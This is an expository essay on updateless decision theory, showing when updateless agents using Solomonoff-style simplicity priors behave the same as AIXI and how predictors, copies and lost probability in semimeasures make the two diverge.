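# Universal and Simplicity Priors as the Standpoint for Updateless Policy Choice

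## Updateless choice and simplicity priors explained

In the usual Bayesian account of decision-making, an agent is updating. It starts with a prior, which assigns probabilities to the ways the world might be before any evidence comes in. It then conditions the prior on what it observes and takes the action with the highest expected value under the resulting beliefs. An updateless agent instead uses its prior to choose a policy, which is a rule that assigns an action to every possible history of observations and actions. Before observing anything, it calculates each policy's expected value under the prior, called the policy's ex ante value. It then follows the policy with the highest ex ante value, whatever it later observes.

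An updateless agent still reacts to what it sees, since its policy can prescribe different actions after different observations. But it never re-evaluates policies with updated probabilities, so its choices depend much more on the prior than an updating agent's do. One well-known candidate for the prior is Ray Solomonoff's universal prior, from 1964. It comes from algorithmic information theory, which measures the complexity of data by the length of the programs that produce it. The universal prior gives some probability to everything a computer program could generate, and more to what a short program could generate. Solomonoff designed it for prediction by updating, and its merits for an agent that does not update are much less clear.

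### Counterfactual mugging

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Vladimir Nesov, 2009) gives the case that best separates the two kinds of agent. Omega, a perfectly reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. On tails, Omega asks the agent for 100 dollars. On heads, Omega pays the agent 10,000 dollars, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The agent first hears of the arrangement after the coin has landed tails. The offer never recurs, so the agent cannot gain from a reputation for paying.

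Before the toss, the policy of paying when asked is worth

$$0.5 \times 10{,}000 - 0.5 \times 100 = 4{,}950 \text{ dollars,}$$

and the policy of refusing is worth nothing. An updateless agent therefore pays. An updating agent that has seen tails gives heads a probability of zero, finds that paying would simply cost it 100 dollars, and refuses.

Nesov left it to readers to say whether paying is an example of winning, and they disagreed. One objected that the coin has already landed and that, without repetition, handing over the money cannot help win the 10,000 dollars. That is correct, but defenders of paying can accept it because their argument is about which agent does better across both ways the coin could have fallen. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) argues more generally that an agent that selects policies can always select the one that imitates conditioning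 on its observations, while an agent that conditions cannot always imitate policy selection. Selecting policies therefore never does worse as judged by the prior, though this is little reassurance to an agent with reason to distrust its prior.

Causal decision theory rates an action by what it brings about, and evidential decision theory rates it by what it would indicate about the world. According to LessWrong's entry *Updateless Decision Theory*, both refuse Omega when asked, but both would have accepted a binding commitment if offered one early enough. For the causal theory, that means before Omega examines the agent to make its prediction. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) accordingly treats updating as a separate axis from the choice among causal, evidential and functional theories, which makes six theories in all. A functional theory asks what follows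 if the agent's decision procedure has a certain output.

### Dai's proposal and its correction

Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, turned this way of choosing into a general procedure, later called updateless decision theory (UDT). Dai models the agent as an algorithm S that receives a string X, containing all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output. The universe is also a program, or one of a list of candidate programs P1, P2, P3 and so on, some of which call S as a subroutine. The output of S on X affects every program that calls S on X, and can also affect a program in which Omega only works out what S would do. S has a utility function over the ways the programs might run, and returns the output with the highest expected utility across all of them.

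This procedure does not involve updating. If a program never calls S on X and does not otherwise depend on the output, it contributes the same amount to every option, so S can ignore it. S does not need to set that program's probability to zero and rescale the rest. Dai uses an urn example to show that the procedure can still produce the same results as ordinary learning. Balls are drawn without replacement from an urn containing five red and five white balls. The agent predicts the colour of each ball and earns a logarithmic score that punishes confident mistakes. The mapping from past draws to predictions with the best average score over all possible orders assigns red a probability equal to the proportion of red balls remaining, which is 1/2 at the start and 4/9 after one red ball is drawn. A Bayesian who updated would give the same probabilities.

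The 2009 version chose an output only for the input it had received, so it needed some view of what it would do on other inputs. *Updateless Decision Theory* illustrates the problem with a coin flip. The agent sees the result and chooses between 10 and 20 dollars. A simulation determines what it would have chosen had the coin landed the other way, and if the two choices differ, it gets nothing. If the agent expects that it would have taken 10 dollars after the other result, its best choice is also 10, and it could reason the same way after that result. Dai corrected this fault in 2010 with UDT 1.1, which compares whole input-output maps. Of the four maps here, two give different choices for the two results and earn nothing, one earns 10 dollars, and one earns 20, so the agent takes 20.

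McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the corrected rule in compact form. For each map $f$ from inputs to outputs, the agent computes

$$EU(f) = \sum_{E} P_f(E)\,U(E),$$

where $E$ is a joint history of all the world programs, $U(E)$ is its utility, and $P_f(E)$ is the probability of that history if the agent implements $f$. It finds the best map $f^*$ before looking at any input, and on receiving X it returns $f^*(X)$. Such a map is a policy in the sense above, and $EU(f)$ is its ex ante value. The probabilities $P_f$ come from what Dai calls a "mathematical intuition", a subroutine for estimating how programs would run, whose workings Dai did not specify.

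The proposal also does not determine how much each world program should count. Dai observes that if what the agent wants from one program is independent of what happens in another, its preferences amount to a probability distribution over the programs, which gives their weights, and a utility function for each. In the mugging, the heads and tails worlds have equal weight "by assumption", as Slepnev (2010) writes in *Another attempt to explain UDT*. An early reply to Nesov, *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009), had already raised the question of where the two 0.5s come from.

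The exact prior matters little in the original case, since paying has the higher ex ante value whenever the probability of heads is above 1/101. It matters more once the prior includes other predictors. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* invented No-mega, who pays 10,000 dollars to agents that would have refused Omega. Suppose the agent will meet No-mega with probability $p$ and Omega otherwise. Paying Omega is then worth $4{,}950(1-p)$ dollars and refusing is worth $10{,}000p$, so refusing becomes the better policy once $p$ passes about 0.33. An updating agent that has met Omega can ignore No-mega, but an updateless agent must decide how probable No-mega was to begin with, which requires a prior over worlds that the puzzles don't specify.

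Dai took up the problem a few months later in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009) and found something arbitrary in every interpretation of the weights, whether they express belief, degrees of reality, or how much the agent cares about each world. The universal prior is an attempt to limit this arbitrariness.

### Program length as a measure of simplicity

A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer, and a universal Turing machine can run any program that any other Turing machine can run. To measure simplicity one first fixes a universal machine $U$, the reference machine. Its programming language settles which things have short descriptions, so a different choice of machine gives a different ranking of worlds. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object $x$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on this machine:

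$$K(x) = \min\{\ell(p) : U(p) = x\}.$$

A string of a million zeros has low complexity, because a short loop can print it. A typical record of a million coin tosses has a complexity of around a million bits, because no program much shorter than the record can print it.

Now feed the reference machine random bits, one fair coin toss for each position on its input tape. The chance that the tape begins with a particular program $p$ is $2^{-\ell(p)}$, so each extra bit halves it. The Solomonoff prior $M(x)$ is the probability that the machine's output begins with the string $x$:

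$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x} 2^{-\ell(p)}.$$

The sum leaves out any program that merely extends a shorter one already in it. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, see two old maxims reflected in this sum. Epicurus advised keeping every theory consistent with the evidence, and a program stays in the sum as long as it fits the data. Ockham advised preferring the simplest theory, and short programs dominate the sum.

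A toy machine makes the arithmetic visible. It is far from universal, having only three programs.

| Program | Length | Weight | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 bit | 1/2 | 1111… without end |
| 10 | 2 bits | 1/4 | 1010… without end |
| 110 | 3 bits | 1/8 | 11, then nothing more |

If the tape begins with 111, which has probability 1/8, the machine prints nothing. The endless run of ones has complexity 1, and the alternating sequence has complexity 2. All three programs print a 1 first, so $M(1) = 7/8$. Two of them print a second 1, so $M(11) = 1/2 + 1/8 = 5/8$. Only the first program prints a third 1, and none prints 110, so $M(111) = 1/2$ and $M(110) = 0$.

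These last two values add up to 1/2, which is less than the 5/8 for 11, the string that both of their strings extend. The missing 1/8 belongs to the program that stopped printing. A probability-like function that can lose some of its total in this way is called a semimeasure. The Solomonoff prior is one, because every universal machine has some programs that stop printing. One can read the missing probability as the chance that the world ends or the agent dies, though Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, regard semimeasures as mainly a technical convenience.

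### Worlds that respond to actions

The Solomonoff prior covers a sequence that the observer only watches. An agent also acts, so it needs probabilities for what it will perceive given what it does. An environment in this sense takes in the agent's actions and gives out percepts, each made up of an observation and a reward. What it gives out at any time may depend on past actions but not on future ones. The universal mixture $\xi$ combines all environments that are lower semicomputable, meaning that an algorithm can produce ever better lower bounds on their probabilities, though it may never establish how close it has come. Writing $e$ for a string of percepts and $a$ for the actions taken, the definition in Leike and Hutter is

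$$\xi(e \,\|\, a) = \sum_{\nu} w_\nu\, \nu(e \,\|\, a),$$

where every environment $\nu$ has a positive weight $w_\nu$ and the weights sum to at most one. The usual choice is $w_\nu = 2^{-K(\nu)}$, with $K(\nu)$ the complexity of the environment's place in a list of all of them. One can also feed the reference machine random bits alongside the agent's actions, as with $M$, and this yields an equivalent mixture, if not always exactly the same numbers.

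A mixture of this kind is enough to score policies. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) defines a policy's value under a distribution over environments as the probability-weighted sum of its total reward in each environment. If three environments have the toy machine's weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, a policy that earns a reward of 1 only in the simplest environment scores 1/2. A policy that earns 1 in each of the other two and nothing in the simplest scores 3/8. The first policy ranks higher even though it earns nothing in two of the three environments.

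AIXI is Hutter's ideal agent, which takes the actions that maximise expected reward under a universal mixture. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes it in one line. At step $k$ of a life of $m$ steps, with observations $o$ and rewards $r$, AIXI takes the action

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

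The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum runs over every environment program $q$ that would produce exactly the listed percepts in response to the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$, and weights each by its simplicity. The bracket contains the reward still to come. The alternating sums and maxima average over what AIXI might perceive next and pick the best action at each point, in chronological order. No algorithm computes these actions exactly in general, so AIXI defines ideal behaviour but cannot serve as a design.

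AIXI is an updating agent. The condition under the last sum includes its past percepts, so any program that contradicts them drops out. Hutter describes AIXI's learning as this elimination. In the toy machine, an observer who has seen 11 can discard the alternating sequence and assign probability 4/5 to the program for endless ones and 1/5 to the program that stops. An updateless agent with the same prior keeps the alternating world at its prior weight of 1/4. If the agent's choices after seeing 11 affect that world, for example because a predictor there works out what the agent would do, the agent still takes that world into account.

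An updating agent can correct a poor prior with evidence, at least when its only task is prediction. If it uses the universal prior $M$ to predict a computable binary sequence, the number of mistakes it makes is at most a constant multiple of the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity, and changing the reference machine changes that complexity by at most a constant. An updateless agent never revises its prior, so it can't correct a poor one this way. In *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*, Demski (2024) imagines designers who already know the right utility function and have a working updateless procedure, and asks whether they should give it a broad prior like Solomonoff's.

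## Why updating makes no difference when nothing predicts the agent

An updateless agent and an updating agent with the same prior act differently in the counterfactual mugging, but in most decision problems they act the same. If the environment responds only to what the agent has actually done, and the agent remembers its history, then the policy with the highest ex ante value under a universal mixture is the one AIXI follows by updating. The proof is little more than rearranging a sum, but it depends on several conditions, and the two agents can choose differently when one of them fails.

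### An example with two environments

Suppose the prior contains only two environments, with weights 0.8 and 0.2. Each first shows a signal, either g or b. Environment 1 shows g with probability 0.9, and environment 2 shows it with probability 0.3. The agent then takes action x, which gives a reward of 1 only in environment 1, or action y, which gives a reward of 1 only in environment 2. Multiplying each environment's weight by the probability of each signal in that environment gives the prior weights of the four combinations of environment and signal.

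| Signal | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| g | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 | 0.78 |
| b | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 | 0.22 |

Of the four policies, taking x after g and y after b has the highest ex ante value, 0.86, because it earns the reward in the situations with weights 0.72 and 0.14. Always taking x has value 0.80, always taking y has value 0.20, and taking y after g and x after b has value 0.14. An updateless agent therefore takes x after g and y after b.

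An updating agent waits for the signal before choosing. If it sees g, it divides 0.72 and 0.06 by their total of 0.78, gives environment 1 a probability of 0.92, and takes x. If it sees b, it divides 0.08 and 0.14 by their total of 0.22, gives environment 2 a probability of 0.64, and takes y. This is the same policy the updateless agent chooses. To decide what to do after b, the updateless agent in effect compares 0.08 with 0.14, because whatever it earns after g adds the same amount to both options. Dividing both numbers by 0.22, as the updating agent does, cannot change which is larger.

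### The general proof

Let $h$ be a finite history of actions and percepts, and let $\nu(h)$ be the probability that environment $\nu$ produces the percepts in $h$ if the agent takes the actions in $h$. Let $r(h)$ be the last reward in $h$, and let $\gamma_t$ be the discount weight on a reward at step $t$. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, there are finitely many actions and percepts, and the discount weights have a finite sum. These assumptions guarantee that a best policy exists. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives a case without discounting in which no best policy exists. The agent can collect only one reward, worth $1 - 1/t$ if collected at step $t$, so waiting one more step is always better.

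The first step is to write the ex ante value of a policy $\pi$ as a weighted sum over environments and then group its terms by history. Let $H(\pi)$ be the set of histories in which every action is the one $\pi$ prescribes. Each reward belongs to exactly one history, the one it ends, so

$$\sum_\nu w_\nu V_\nu^\pi \;=\; \sum_\nu w_\nu \sum_{h \in H(\pi)} \gamma_{|h|}\, r(h)\, \nu(h) \;=\; \sum_{h \in H(\pi)} \gamma_{|h|}\, r(h)\, \xi(h),$$

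where $|h|$ is the number of steps in $h$ and $\xi(h) = \sum_\nu w_\nu \nu(h)$ is the universal mixture. Changing the order of the sums is safe because no term is negative.

In the literature on AIXI, a policy's ex ante value under a universal prior is called its Legg-Hutter intelligence. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007 to measure an agent's intelligence by the reward it earns across all computable environments, with more weight on the simpler ones. The 2007 version admitted only computable environments that never lose probability, and had no explicit discounting. Leike and Hutter define the measure as a policy's value in the universal mixture before any percept arrives, divided by the sum of the discount weights to keep scores between 0 and 1. An updateless agent with a universal prior therefore ranks policies by their Legg-Hutter intelligence.

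The second step is to pick a history $h$ that the policy can reach, and to consider changing only what the policy does at $h$ and afterwards. Histories that do not extend $h$ contribute the same amount as before. The only part of the ex ante value that changes is

$$\sum_{h' \text{ extending } h} \gamma_{|h'|}\, r(h')\, \xi(h'),$$

where $h'$ still ranges over histories in $H(\pi)$.

The third step is to write $\xi(h')$ as $\xi(h)\,\xi(h' \mid h)$, the probability of reaching $h$ times the probability of continuing from there to $h'$. The changeable part becomes

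$$\xi(h) \sum_{h' \text{ extending } h} \gamma_{|h'|}\, r(h')\, \xi(h' \mid h).$$

An updating agent at $h$ maximises this sum without the factor $\xi(h)$ in front. To see that this is ordinary updating, expand the conditional probability:

$$\xi(h' \mid h) = \sum_\nu \frac{w_\nu\, \nu(h)}{\xi(h)}\, \nu(h' \mid h).$$

The fraction is the weight that Bayes' rule gives environment $\nu$ after $h$. Nothing the agent does from $h$ onwards affects $\xi(h)$, so dividing by it doesn't change which continuation is best.

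The result for single histories extends to whole policies. Suppose the policy with the highest ex ante value had a continuation after some reachable history $h$ that an updating agent would rank below another. Switching to the better continuation would leave all the other terms unchanged and raise the ex ante value by $\xi(h)$ times the difference, so the original policy could not have been the best. In the other direction, AIXI's policy has the highest expected value after every history, given what AIXI has observed. This includes the empty history, where AIXI has observed nothing and its beliefs are the prior, so its policy also has the highest ex ante value.

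If the agent has a finite lifetime, one can also check the result by choosing the best last action after each history and working backwards. If the agent lives forever, two policies that agree for the first $k$ steps can differ in value by at most the discount weight that remains after step $k$, which shrinks to zero as $k$ grows.

Hutter's one-line formula for AIXI never rescales the weights of the programs that fit past percepts, so it already leaves out the division. Wyeth and Hutter extend the result to agents with a much wider class of utility functions. A policy that maximises such an agent's ex ante value stays optimal at all later times, except in cases with a total probability of zero. They also observe that after any history the agent can keep maximising the undivided expression, restricted to histories that extend the one it has seen.

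### What each condition rules out

The second step of the proof assumes that $\nu(h)$ depends only on the actions and percepts in $h$. This assumption fails when there is a predictor. In the counterfactual mugging, the reward after heads depends on what the policy would do after tails, so changing the action after tails also changes a term for a different history. The environments in a universal mixture receive the agent's actions one at a time, not its policy, so the proof covers all of them.

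The agent must also remember its history. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2023) uses the standard counterexample, an absent-minded driver who passes two motorway exits and cannot tell which one she has reached, so a single rule must cover both. Leaving at the first exit is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. If she must always do the same thing, the better policy is to continue, which is worth 1. But when a driver with this policy reaches an exit, she thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second, so leaving now seems to be worth 2. If she acts on this reasoning, she leaves at the first exit and gets 0. The proof fails here because the driver receives the same input twice on one journey. Changing her response to it also changes her chance of reaching the second exit, which the proof treats as a fixed factor.

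If the driver continues with probability 2/3, her expected payoff is 4/3, more than under either fixed rule, and the conflict with updating disappears. At a junction, she assigns probability 3/5 to its being the first, so leaving and continuing are both worth 1.6 and she has no reason to change her plan. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) proves that every game with imperfect recall has at least one policy that is stable in this sense. An agent that never unknowingly faces the same decision twice doesn't need to randomise, since such problems always have an optimal deterministic policy, as *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) notes. But such an agent can still settle on a worse policy if it forgets its own choices. Suppose it chooses x or y, forgets which, and then chooses again, where two x's are worth 2, two y's are worth 1, and one of each is worth nothing. If it expects to have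 chosen y, it chooses y again, although choosing x twice is the better policy. AIXI avoids these problems because its policy takes the whole history as input.

The next condition concerns discounting. Many people prefer 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 dollars in 30 days, and reverse that preference once the 30 days are up. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, let an agent use a different list of discount weights at each time $k$, with $d^k_t$ the weight it then gives to a reward at time $t$. They prove that the agent keeps to its plans in every environment exactly when each later list is a rescaled copy of the first:

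$$d^k_t = \alpha_k\, d^1_t \quad \text{for all } t \ge k.$$

Like $\xi(h)$, the constant $\alpha_k$ is then a factor that the agent cannot change. Geometric discounting, which reduces the weight by the same proportion at each step, and a fixed lifetime both meet this condition. A horizon that is always the same number of steps ahead does not, as *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) also points out.

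Lattimore and Hutter give an example of how badly an agent can do when its discount weights change over time. The agent cares only about the current step and the next one, and can collect a single reward that grows towards 1 the longer it waits. At the first step it plans to collect 2/3 at the second. At the second step it sees a larger reward one step ahead and waits again, and it keeps waiting forever and earns nothing. An updateless agent that started with the same weights would collect the 2/3 as planned, though it would be indifferent to everything after the second step. Lattimore and Hutter also bound the loss by how much the weights change over time, so small inconsistencies, such as rounding errors in geometric discounting, cannot produce behaviour this bad.

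The proof also needs the history to have a positive probability. If $\xi(h)$ is zero, what the policy prescribes after $h$ doesn't affect its ex ante value. A universal mixture gives every finite sequence of percepts some probability, since some computable environment produces it whatever the agent does. The only histories with zero probability are those that begin with an action the policy never takes. AIXI's definition requires the best continuation even after these histories, while a high ex ante value does not, but the difference never affects behaviour.

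A low probability has a milder effect. In the two-environment example, always taking x scores only 0.06 less than the best policy. The whole loss comes from histories that begin with b, and the expected loss given b is 0.06/0.22, or about 0.27. A policy that is nearly the best ex ante can therefore do poorly after a rare observation.

When actions tie, an updating agent and an updateless one might settle on different policies, but neither would expect to do better by switching. For instance, with prior weights of 7/8 and 1/8 in the same example, x and y are equally good after b, so two policies share the highest ex ante value.

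### Probability that the mixture loses

A semimeasure can lose probability because some programs stop producing percepts. The proof doesn't require the probabilities of the next percept to add up to one, but it does assume the recursive value function, which counts each reward in full once it has arrived, whether or not the environment continues afterwards. Hutter's original definition used an iterative value function, which counts rewards only in histories that continue to the end of the agent's lifetime, or forever if its lifetime is infinite. The two value functions agree if the environment never loses probability.

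Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *On the Computability of AIXI* that the iterative version does not maximise expected reward. In their example, one action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while the other gives a tiny reward and the environment continues forever with no further reward. The iterative agent chooses the tiny reward because it does not count rewards in histories that end.

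The iterative version can also make an updating agent depart from its ex ante policy. Suppose an agent has already received a reward of 1. It can now take a safe action that gives a reward of 0.5, or a risky one that gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and otherwise ends the environment before giving it.

| Way of counting | Choice | Safe | Risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative | Ex ante | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 | 0.7 × (1 + 1) = 1.4 |
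| Iterative | After the first reward | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Recursive | Ex ante | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 | 1 + 0.7 = 1.7 |
| Recursive | After the first reward | 0.5 | 0.7 |

Under the iterative count, an early ending would cancel the first reward, so an agent choosing ex ante must take that loss into account. An updating agent considers only future rewards and risks the early ending. Hutter's one-line formula has the same problem because it counts only programs that print all $m$ percepts. The equivalence therefore holds for the recursive version of AIXI, which Leike and Hutter also use in *Bad Universal Priors*.

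Counting rewards recursively in effect assigns a value to the lost probability. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret this probability as the agent's chance of dying. They prove that every policy has the same value as it would if the agent, instead of dying, entered a state that gives zero reward forever. The ranking of policies therefore depends on where zero lies on the reward scale, so adding a constant to every reward, which normally leaves the ranking unchanged, can change it. For example, suppose an agent knows its environment and can either continue at a reward of 0.4 per step or end the interaction. It will continue, but if we subtract 1 from all its rewards, it will end the interaction. An updateless agent has the same sensitivity because it maximises the same sum.

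Martin and colleagues also prove that AIXI's estimate of its risk of dying, along the path it actually follows, falls to zero over time regardless of the true risk. An updateless agent ends up behaving the same way without revising anything. If an environment has a 0.1 chance of ending at each step, it contributes less than a thirty-thousandth of its prior weight to a history of 100 steps, so it hardly affects which continuation is best after that history.

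Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the case for reading lost probability as death is strong. They suggest that it could equally represent ignorance, because a program that stops printing has only stopped making predictions. On this reading, the semimeasure stands for a set of probability distributions, each of which divides the missing probability differently among possible continuations, and a policy's value is its expected value under the worst of them. If zero is the lowest possible reward, the worst continuation gives zero reward forever, so the policy's value is again the recursive value.

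If the lowest reward is above zero, reading an ending as death can lead to a different policy than reading it as the point where predictions stop. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, action 1 always gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives 2 but has a 1/2 chance of ending the environment first. The discount weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always taking action 1 is worth 1. If an ending is death, always taking action 2 is worth 2/3. If an ending means only that predictions stop, the agent receives at least 1 per step afterwards, so the worst-case value of always taking action 2 is 4/3. Updating still makes no difference within either reading, because Wyeth and Hutter show that this worst-case value is itself an ordinary expected value, with each unfinished history counted at the value of its worst continuation. The pessimism is harder to justify, since they concede that ignorance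 alone does not require it. They suggest looking for a principled way to redistribute the lost probability instead.

The usual method, due to Solomonoff, rescales the predictions at each step so that they add up to one. In the toy machine of the previous section, endless ones and the alternating sequence had weights of 1/2 and 1/4. Rescaling changes these to 5/7 and 2/7, because the weight of the program that stops after printing 11 passes to endless ones, the only sequence that continues from there. The ratio between the two worlds rises from 2 to 2.5. An agent that updates on this rescaled prior again follows its ex ante policy, but rescaling can change what that policy is.

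### Consequences for results about AIXI

Under these conditions, every theorem about how AIXI's prior affects its behaviour also applies to an updateless agent with the same prior. This includes the negative results in *Bad Universal Priors*, where an unlucky choice of reference machine leads AIXI to follow a terrible policy. It also includes the optimality result that *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes informally. No other agent earns a higher expected reward than AIXI on average across all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. Some agents do better in particular environments, so the value of this guarantee depends on the weights.

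Solomonoff's guarantees for prediction, including the bound on the number of mistakes, also hold for an updateless predictor that earns a reward for each correct bit and cannot influence the sequence. Such a predictor meets all the conditions, so it gives the same answers as an updating one, as in Dai's urn example.

When the conditions hold, updating also gives an agent no better chance of recovering from a bad prior. Leike and Hutter point out that AIXI learns the value of the actions it takes, but not in general the value of those it avoids. If its prior wrongly treats some action as disastrous, AIXI may never try the action and so never discover the error. An updateless agent with the same prior would avoid the action for just as long. The prior matters more for an updateless agent only when one of the conditions fails, for example when a predictor makes rewards in one history depend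 on what the agent would do in another.

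## How predictors and copies change the calculation

As the previous section showed, an updateless agent with AIXI's mixture acts just as AIXI does, because none of the environments in the mixture can respond to what the agent would have done in a different situation. It therefore refuses to pay in the counterfactual mugging. To build an agent that pays, one has to both drop the updating and change the worlds in the prior. Since 2011, several researchers have tried to combine a simplicity prior with worlds that contain predictors or copies of the agent, but most of the resulting agents still condition on what they observe.

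### What AIXI does when something predicts it

An environment $\nu$ gives the probability $\nu(e_t \mid h, a_t)$ of the next percept $e_t$, given the history $h$ so far and the latest action $a_t$. The policy does not appear. Suppose we try to write the counterfactual mugging in this form, and let $q$ be the probability that the environment pays out 10,000 dollars after heads. Paying on tails is then worth

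$$0.5 \times 10{,}000\,q - 0.5 \times 100 = 5{,}000\,q - 50 \text{ dollars,}$$

and refusing is worth $5{,}000\,q$. Refusing is better by 50 dollars whatever $q$ is, so it is also better under any weighted mixture of such environments. The real game needs $q = 1$ for an agent that would pay and $q = 0$ for an agent that would refuse, and no single environment can have both values. A universal mixture does contain environments that reward the agent later for having paid, but those describe a different game, in which paying brings the reward about.

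In a policy-dependent environment, the probabilities have the form $\nu(e_t \mid h, a_t, \pi)$, where $\pi$ is the whole policy. One way to build such environments is to let their programs call the policy on any history, as Dai's world programs call the agent's algorithm S. A short program can then run the counterfactual mugging. It tosses the coin and, on heads, calls the policy on the history in which the coin landed tails. If the policy pays in that history, the program gives the agent the reward. One can still add up a policy's value over all such programs, weighted by simplicity, but the proof that updating makes no difference no longer applies.

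AIXI's environments can imitate some predictors without this extension. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take either an opaque box alone or the opaque box together with a transparent one that contains 1,000 dollars. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. AIXI learns what was in the box only after it has chosen, so an environment can simply make the contents depend on the choice. Other environments fix the contents beforehand. If AIXI gives a total probability of $p$ to environments in which the contents follow the choice, taking one box is better than taking both by

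$$1{,}000{,}000\,p - 1{,}000 \text{ dollars,}$$

so AIXI takes one box if $p$ is above 1/1,000. Nesov, who had introduced the counterfactual mugging, went through AIXI's behaviour in these problems in 2011 and concluded that its choice here depends on how its environments divide up, with no reason to expect it to take one box reliably. Experience may not settle the matter either. An AIXI that has always taken both boxes, and has always found the opaque one empty, has seen nothing that tells an environment that reacts to its choice from one in which the box is always empty.

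If both boxes are transparent, AIXI sees the million before it acts. An environment's percepts cannot depend on later actions, so taking both boxes yields $1,000 more in every environment where the choice has no further consequences.

Agents that learn by trial and error have a similar problem. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) summarises a 2021 result by Bell and colleagues about agents that learn a value for each action in environments that depend on the agent's policy. These agents can converge only to ratifiable policies, and may fail to converge to the best policy. A policy is ratifiable if its actions still look best when the environment's response to that policy is held fixed. Taking one box is not ratifiable, because once the predictor has filled the box in response to that policy, taking both boxes would earn 1,000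 dollars more.

Nesov's third case is a prisoner's dilemma against an identical copy. Each player earns 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 3 and the other earns nothing. Nesov expected two AIXI agents to defect, since each would treat the other's move as independent of its own. But the environments that help AIXI in Newcomb's problem exist here too. If AIXI gives probability $p$ to environments in which the other player's move always matches its own, and treats the move as independent otherwise, cooperating is better by $2p - 1$, so AIXI cooperates if $p$ is above 1/2.

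The matching environment is a false description, since the other player is a separate agent, but it predicts correctly as long as the two AIXIs have the same prior, see the same things and break ties in the same way. The true environment is not in the mixture because it contains an AIXI. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that AIXI is not lower semicomputable, so neither is any environment that contains one.

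Pure prediction suffers only limited harm when the prior omits the true environment. A commenter on *Solomonoff Induction, by Shane Legg* notes that no computable human can beat Solomonoff's predictor by more than a constant in total logarithmic score, even in an uncomputable universe that favours the human. This bound does not apply to every kind of bet. Suppose players guess a sequence one bit at a time, winning a dollar for each correct guess and losing a dollar for each wrong one. If each bit is the opposite of the predictor's guess, the predictor loses a dollar every round, while a player who tosses a coin breaks even on average.

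Nesov also objected to how AIXI treats worlds that contain the agent several times. AIXI's programs produce one agent's stream of percepts, so a program has to specify both a world and where in it to read the stream. A world with many copies of the agent then counts once for each copy. Suppose a coin toss leads to 1,000 copies on heads and a single agent on tails, and that specifying any one agent's position takes 20 bits in either case. The heads world then has 1,000 times the weight of the tails world, and AIXI nearly ignores how its choice affects the single agent. The effect is smaller if a short description such as "the only agent" is enough on tails, because singling out one of 1,000 copies then takes about ten more bits. Those bits reduce each copy's weight by a factor of about 1,000, which roughly cancels the effect of having 1,000 copies.

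### UDT-AIXI

As a remedy, Nesov proposed "UDT-AIXI", an ideal agent that would be to updateless decision theory (UDT) what AIXI is to ordinary Bayesian planning. It would use a universal prior over world programs and choose a whole strategy, as in Dai's corrected UDT 1.1, without updating on its observations. A strategy's score in a world would be the reward the agent receives there.

The sketch depends on which worlds are included. Nesov proposed including a world program only if its history depends on which strategy we assume the agent follows. This dependence can exist even if the program never calls the agent's algorithm by name, since the program might contain a different implementation of the same algorithm or a predictor that reasons about the algorithm without running it. Nesov called this ambient dependence.

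UDT-AIXI would be strictly updateless, since neither observations nor past actions would change the weight of any world. But Nesov never wrote down a formula for it, and Slepnev, who had tried to, raised several objections. One was that UDT-AIXI would presumably be uncomputable, like AIXI, and it is hard to see how an uncomputable agent could find itself inside a computable world. Nesov replied that UDT-AIXI should serve as a standard for what a given agent ought to do, and that no agent needs to be able to meet it exactly.

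Slepnev also asked what UDT optimises. He argued that once we fix a set of world programs and a utility function over their histories, what each program does is already determined, so nothing remains to choose. Nesov saw this as a version of the problem of free will. An agent's decision may follow from the laws of physics, but the agent can't use that fact to decide.

The most serious objection concerns options that the agent does not take. In ordinary logic, "if P, then R" is true whenever P is false. Suppose the agent takes action A. An ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power can prove this, and can then also prove that the agent would receive a billion dollars if it took B and a trillion if it took C. Such conditionals are useless for comparing actions. A real agent avoids this problem as long as it cannot yet prove what it will do. Nesov answered that these considerations make sense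 only from the agent's own perspective, while it is still deciding. He suggested that UDT-AIXI might consider which arguments the agent would discover if it had longer to think, but this does not give a rule for computing the value of B.

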